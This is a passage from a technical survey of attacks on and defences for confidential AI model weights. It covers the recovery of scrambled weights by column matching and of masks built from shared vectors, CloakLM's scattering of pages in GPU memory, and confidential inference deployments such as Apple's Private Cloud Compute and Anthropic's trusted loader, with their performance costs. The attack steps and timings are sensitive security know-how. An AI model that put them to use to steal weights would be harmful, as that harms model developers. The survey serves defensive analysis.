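The attacker needs only the scrambled weights and the public model that the company fine-tuned, and does not have to query the victim's model. In six tests, ArrowRevelio correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. On the three classification tasks, the rebuilt models produced the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. The classifiers (ViT-B/16, BERT-base and GPT-2) are small by current standards, but the method does not require small models. Matching takes time proportional to the cube of the number of columns. For the 28,672 columns of the widest matrices in Llama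 3 70B, that is about 2.4 × 10^13 steps, or six and a half hours at an assumed billion steps per second.

Using more secret vectors weakens the attack. With 64, a rebuilt BERT-base agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, no better than guessing between two possible answers, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns.

But removing 512 vectors can take the TEE more work than doing the original multiplication itself. Many of BERT-base's matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns, so multiplying an input by one of them takes about 590,000 multiplications. Correcting for 512 secret vectors takes about 786,000.

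ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. To prove this, they would have had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble the problem. In addition, a standard version of the problem uses uniformly random matrices, while ArrowCloak's matrices come from a trained model. *MOSAIC* (Chiang and colleagues, July 2026) also found a flaw in the designers' argument.

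*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a general attack on this family of schemes and adds two new kinds of scrambling meant to resist it. Xiong reports that LoRO (low-rank obfuscation) slows a model down by a factor of only 1.49. However, ArrowRevelio exploits a low-rank pattern (one built from a few shared vectors) in ArrowCloak, which is a reason for caution about LoRO but doesn't prove that it has the same weakness.

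### Masks made from the same ten vectors

These attacks on scrambling all require a related public model, but the attack that Saini and colleagues published in February 2026 works without one. It therefore also threatens models that a company trained from scratch.

Their main target was TransLinkGuard, a design for language models. It puts each layer's weights in an order known only to the TEE, so the GPU gets useful results only if the activations arrive in a matching order. If the TEE only reordered the activations and sent them back, an attacker could compare the two versions and work out the order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask first, as Slalom does, and later subtracts the mask's effect.

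Calculating the effect of a new mask means multiplying it by a large weight matrix inside the TEE. For Llama 3 8B, this took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. Designers can avoid repeating this multiplication for every new mask by preparing a small set of masks, say ten, and their effects at start-up. For each use, the TEE mixes the masks in new random proportions and mixes their effects in the same proportions. This cuts the time per layer to 0.23 milliseconds.

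The mixtures look random but share a pattern. Suppose there are two prepared masks, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any mixture has the form (a, b, a + b), so its third number is always the sum of the other two. If the activation is (4, 1, 7), the attacker sees (4 + a, 1 + b, 7 + a + b). Subtracting the first two numbers from the third cancels the mask and leaves 7 − 4 − 1 = 2, so the attacker learns something about the activation.

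In Llama 3 8B, the masked activations have 14,336 numbers. Ten prepared masks leave 14,326 independent combinations like this one completely unmasked.

To exploit this, the attacker first sends all-zero activations to the TEE. The TEE returns only the mask, and slightly more than ten samples are enough to learn its pattern. The attacker then sends activations with a single 1 in each position in turn, filters out the mask and sees where the 1 has moved. This reveals the secret order for one layer, and the attacker continues with the next.

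| Model | Queries per layer | Minutes per layer | Time for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 | 3.3 hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 | 34 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 | 8.8 days |

The last column multiplies the time per layer by the number of layers (32, 80 and 126). It leaves out the time to recover a second, shorter secret order in each layer, but the program used only one processor thread and could run faster. *When Agents Handle Secrets* says the attack recovers the 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes, but that is the time for a single layer.

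The rebuilt Llama 3 8B matched the original's score of 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard. They say TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run efficiently, but they do not list it among the designs that explicitly use it. The attack therefore breaks the version they expect people to deploy, but it may not work on the design as published.

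Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, do use the shortcut, to detect tampering. They mix test inputs with known answers into the real data, and make those inputs from a fixed set of vectors. An attacker who compares data from separate sessions can find the pattern the test inputs share, then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else. Freivalds' check isn't open to this attack, because its secret vector never leaves the TEE and there are no test inputs to recognise.

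Preparing more masks only makes the attack take longer, and using a random selection of them each time only increases the number of samples the attacker needs. The proper fix is to use a completely new mask every time, but in the researchers' tests this was 37 to 55 times slower than the shortcut. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.61.

Slalom's one-time masks would also avoid the flaw, since the TEE prepares them beforehand. But at 70 milliseconds per layer, preparing enough masks for a thousand tokens of Llama 3 8B would take about 37 minutes. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same choice between slow schemes and insecure ones, and propose a scheme to resolve it.

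Some designs for phones avoid splitting the model between a trusted and an untrusted chip. ASGARD (summary reprinted in Security Boulevard, 2026) extends the TEE to the accelerator built into an Arm chip and claims almost no slowdown. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) uses TrustZone to protect language models on mobile devices. If such designs work on ordinary phones, there is less reason to accept the risks of scrambling.

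### CloakLM: scattering weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues built after reconstructing models from raw GPU memory, uses no TEE. It trusts the server's operating system, drivers and serving software, and defends against attackers outside them, such as a neighbouring machine that can read GPU memory, another GPU on the same network, or someone with a tap on the PCIe link. These attackers can obtain raw bytes but not the page tables.

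CloakLM makes these bytes harder to collect and put in order:

- It fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with dummy traffic, which slows down an attacker who copies memory over it.
- It loads the layers in a random order, so the order of transfers no longer matches the order of the model.
- It scatters the weights across GPU memory in pages of 2 MB and can move them again later.

The GPU still finds every weight through its page table, so the model's answers don't change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges on contiguous physical memory fell from 91.41% to 2.38%.

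Jain and colleagues could not rebuild a 64 MB model protected by CloakLM in eight hours, although that had been long enough to rebuild an 11 GB model. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from the GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which slows theft but doesn't prevent it.

To test PCIe taps, the researchers simulated the Hermes attack in software because they didn't have the hardware. On an undefended server, the attack perfectly reconstructed a small binary classifier. When CloakLM shuffled the layers, the copy's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, the same as guessing.

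The defence adds little delay. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answers on NVIDIA L40S cards, even when CloakLM moved the pages again every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-weight model and 35.5 seconds to that of a 30-billion-weight model. The paper gives this as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but at two bytes per weight the figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, Llama 3 70B would take about 80 seconds longer to load.

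CloakLM doesn't protect against malware on the host or anyone else who can read the page tables. That includes an attacker using GPUBreach.

CloakLM may also be weaker than it appeared in the test if the attacker has a related public model. It moves the weights but doesn't change their values, so an attacker could match each 2 MB page to the closest part of the public model, much as ArrowMatch does with columns. Jain and colleagues tried page orders blindly, without using the pages' contents.

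CloakLM states that its "goal is cost imposition, not secrecy" and that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence. By this standard, the defence succeeds if rebuilding a stolen model costs more than training an equivalent one. Eight hours of failed attempts with one method is far too little evidence that it meets this standard for a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

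## Confidential inference in production: who relies on it and what it costs

Confidential inference means running a trained model inside a TEE. Apple uses it to hide users' requests from whoever runs the servers, including Apple itself. Dell and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, use it to protect a model's weights on servers at a customer's site. Anthropic has worked on a design that could protect both weights and requests.

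### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design. Apple owned both the model and the servers, so it built PCC to protect requests rather than weights, and it counted its own administrators among the possible attackers.

The original servers use Apple's own chips. A security processor called the Secure Enclave protects the keys that decrypt requests, and the server runs only code that Apple has signed. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use on a faulty server. The only logs and metrics that can leave the server are those Apple has specified in advance. The server deletes a request's data after answering it.

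A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in Apple's public log. Apple enters a measurement of every release in the log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If Apple ran a version that recorded prompts, it would have to publicly log that version's measurement. Researchers might not be able to examine the software at once, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish it.

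Researchers mostly have to work from compiled programs, which are harder to read than source code. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company also publishes the source code of some components, including the filter for outgoing logs, and pays for reports of serious flaws. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statements about its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute servers (Apple, 2025).

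Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a server in its threat model. Apple photographs the components in high resolution at the factory, seals each server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple accepts that an attacker might still compromise a few servers. To keep the attacker from targeting a particular user, an independent relay hides each user's network address, and the device encrypts each request for only some of the servers.

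These measures also limit the harm from a flaw in the serving code. An attacker who exploited one might read requests on the compromised server, but could not direct a particular person's requests to it. Apple also wrote the software that controls inference in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, and periodically recycles the memory that holds user data.

### PCC on NVIDIA GPUs

At its developer conference in June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some of its new models on Google Cloud. The servers use NVIDIA GPUs in confidential computing mode, Intel CPUs with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

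Apple no longer makes these chips or runs the data center, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several ways the company tries to make up for this. Apple treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base, subject to the same rules on publication and administrator access, rather than relying on TDX alone to keep out a malicious host. Attested keys stay in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

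Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. Any component that could leak user data needs attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. This should make an attack like TEE.fail much harder, because a stolen Intel key would not be enough to impersonate a server. The precaution is reasonable even without physical attackers, because Google Cloud reported a flaw in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April.

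Apple said it would phase in these protections during a preview over the summer, and promised a fuller technical description later in the year.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a general design for a service in which the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider don't trust one another. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. The design has three components:

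- **The inference service** receives encrypted weights and prompts. A small program inside a TEE decrypts them and runs the model.
- **Model provisioning** covers encrypting the weights and storing their key. A key server releases the key only to a TEE that passes attestation.
- **The build environment** is where engineers write and compile the program that runs in the TEE.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a confidential inference system the company was building for itself. Some accelerators don't support confidential computing, so Anthropic put a small loader in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. It accepts only accelerator programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has signed.

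Most of the serving software stays outside the loader and handles only encrypted data. Engineers can therefore change it often, and a flaw in it should not expose weights or prompts, although a flaw in the loader could expose both. Another server, which splits prompts into tokens, also handles them in plaintext and needs its own protection.

In 2025 the loader could not yet share encrypted main memory with an accelerator, so Anthropic relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This version would help much more against an intruder in Anthropic's own systems than against a dishonest cloud provider. Anthropic described the work as early-stage and did not promise a product.

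### How a confidential service can still leak

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks that come with the underlying technology from those that the service's developers introduce. The first group includes side channels, physical attacks, tampered hardware and stolen attestation keys. TEE.fail demonstrated the theft of attestation keys four months after this analysis was published.

Many of the new risks concern the key server, because an attacker who obtains the key can decrypt a stolen model file without attacking the TEE. For example, if the key is stored in a cloud provider's ordinary key service, someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change the rules for releasing it and then request it. The provider could also bypass those rules.

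The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine, but then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. If the key server is inside the TEE, the key never leaves the TEE. This design is harder to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key.

Attackers can also exploit old software. If the owner replaces a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove the old one's measurement from the key server's list, an attacker can start the old loader, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Apple faces a similar problem if devices continue to accept an old release from its log.

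### Weights on a customer's premises

Some customers want to run a developer's private model on their own servers so that their data stays in-house. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect weights and company data on Dell's on-premises systems. In this one-sentence account, NVIDIA does not name the model or explain who can inspect the software.

NVIDIA has published a reference design for such arrangements. According to NVIDIA, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code, while the customer decides which inputs enter, where outputs go and what the system may log. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the same kind of key release as Anthropic's design and warns that the approach doesn't cover vulnerabilities in the application.

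That exception matters more here than in Apple's service, because the customer who might want to steal the weights also sends the prompts. The customer can keep trying inputs until one exploits a flaw in the serving software and exposes the weights. The customer also has the physical access that TEE.fail requires, so a developer that accepts these terms still relies on the customer's honesty and on a contract to enforce it.

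In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed a standard for confidential inference called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). A developer uses it to list the conditions a server must meet before receiving the key to the weights, and can refuse access later if those conditions change. Refusing access can't recover weights that someone has already copied.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE tested the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite shows much less, because its 91 tests use artificial attestation evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. OPAQUE acknowledges that WCM also can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen attestation key.

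### What users and developers need to verify

Attestation identifies the software on a server but doesn't show whether that software keeps prompts secret. Users therefore need someone they trust to inspect it, which is why Apple publishes its releases. A developer protecting its weights has less need to publish its software, because it can recognise that software from the attested measurement. NVIDIA's reference design lets the developer keep the source code secret, but the customer then can't confirm how the code handles prompts. To protect its prompts, the customer would have to block the software's network connections and check everything that leaves the server.

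When both the prompts and the weights are secret, each side has to verify the server before sending anything. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that contains no secrets, so that the developer, the cloud provider and ideally the users can read its source code. The weights arrive separately as encrypted data.

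If someone else compiles the source code, they could add a hidden function that reading the source would not reveal. The safest solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces an identical program. Each party can then compile the source and compare the result with the program on the server.

Users also need their encrypted connection to end inside the TEE, because otherwise an ordinary web server in front of it can read every prompt. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how Hazy Research, a Stanford group, had to write its own software for this because turning on confidential computing on an H100 and an AMD CPU did not secure the path from the user's computer. Google Cloud now offers software that sets up such a connection.

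| Deployment | Who must still be trusted | Who can inspect the software |
|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's servers | Apple as chip maker | Anyone, mostly as compiled programs |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, with cross-checks between manufacturers | Anyone, once Apple publishes it |
| Anthropic's 2025 version | Anthropic's code reviewers and the cloud provider | Anthropic's engineers; the company was considering outside checks |
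| Dell and SpaceXAI | The chip makers, and the customer not to tamper with the hardware | Not stated |

### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. It tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens produced per second) by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. The loss was 2% or less in only two of the fourteen tests. NVIDIA also measured the wait for the first token but left it out of the published table.

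Two researchers at Confidential.ai compared runs with and without confidential computing on a single server with eight B200 GPUs, and published the results in June 2026 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The table includes NVIDIA's figures for comparison.

| Task | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 1,024-token prompts (NVIDIA) | B300 server | 2.0–7.5% |
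| Qwen 3.5, 8,192-token prompts (NVIDIA) | B300 server | 1.0–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Four B200s | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Eight B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| One-GPU service, tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| One-GPU service, standard software | One B200 | 35–39% |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The large loss with standard software comes mainly from how the CPU submits work to the GPU. Each routine the CPU submits takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the command travels over an encrypted channel. In a simplified model, each step generated one token for each of eight requests and took 181 submissions, and confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds.

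At 12 microseconds each, the 181 submissions would add 2.2 milliseconds, but the researchers measured 3.7. They describe 12 microseconds as a minimum and found delays of about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs. They nearly eliminated the added time with CUDA graphs, a feature that lets the CPU submit the whole step at once. The step then took 2.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.50 without confidential computing.

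A larger **batch size** lets one step serve more requests, so the fixed overhead of submitting work takes up a smaller share of the total time. A larger model has the same effect because each step spends more time on arithmetic. But a model too large for one GPU has to send activations between GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic too. This explains why MiniMax-M2.7 lost more speed on eight GPUs than on four. Four GPUs also produced 94% as many tokens as eight, so an operator would gain little by using more.

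In NVIDIA's tests with short prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128. With the fixed overhead alone, the loss would have fallen as requests increased. Traffic between GPUs may explain the rise, but NVIDIA doesn't break down the delay. The Confidential.ai researchers found that processing prompts added more overhead than generating answers, yet NVIDIA's losses were smaller with long prompts, and the published figures don't explain the difference.

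Data transfer between the CPU and GPU is slower because one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. In tests, data moved at about 10 GB per second. At that speed, loading the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B onto one B200 would take at least 14 seconds, but the server does this only at start-up. A service that constantly moves its KV cache to and from main memory would be slowed for as long as it runs.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* measured a slowdown of 21% to 30%, but with other models and software, so the difference doesn't show how much Blackwell improved the hardware. The 35% to 39% loss on an untuned B200 suggests that software accounts for much of the difference.

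Confidential mode also makes slow programs harder to diagnose, because NVIDIA's detailed timing and profiling tools are unavailable. Confidential.ai initially measured a 16% performance loss on a task whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. It assumed the mode was secure and did not measure attestation or start-up time. For an operator with tuned software, a loss of a few per cent is probably acceptable if it could not otherwise serve the customer.

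### RAND's security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND defined five security levels for a developer's weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, concern attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable governments. RAND recommends these levels for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what the report asks of confidential computing at SL4 and above:

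- The TEE has protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and stays there.
- Auditors approve the code in advance, someone signs it, and it uses the weights only for the model's work.

RAND also recommends that at SL5 a team of experts search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

After TEE.fail, standard Intel and AMD servers can't be said to meet the first condition on their own. The second condition rules out an ordinary cloud key service. Anthropic's 2025 version of confidential inference addressed the third condition but left physical security to its cloud providers. The company presented it as one part of its effort to protect weights and did not claim to have reached SL4.

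### Adoption by late 2026

Google, another frontier developer, runs a service called Private AI Compute. Google describes a chain of servers, each admitted only after attestation, that starts in AMD confidential virtual machines and leads to models on its own accelerators (TPUs). However, elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Google calls the TPU part a "hardened" platform rather than an enclave, which suggests that it depends more on Google's own controls.

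Cohere, a smaller developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it runs models in a confidential virtual machine and checks that machine with Intel's verification service.

The cloud provider Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had confidential computing in production on B200 servers and claimed to be among the first. CoreWeave, a larger provider, was still planning to protect data in use. It intends to start with selected customers' dedicated machines on NVIDIA's Rubin generation, which it expects to receive in the last quarter of 2026.

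*When Agents Handle Secrets* reports a survey by the market research firm IDC of more than 600 IT managers, which found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production in 2025 and 57% were testing it. These figures cover all kinds of computing, so they don't measure how many AI models run this way.

There appears to be no public information on how much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's main service, if any, runs in confidential mode. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70% chance that both companies will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. This is one writer's forecast, and the post includes no confirmation from either company.

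A developer that adopts confidential computing may not be able to use it everywhere. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. The same weights may therefore be in a TEE in one data centre and in ordinary memory in another, where a thief could copy them without having to break the TEE.
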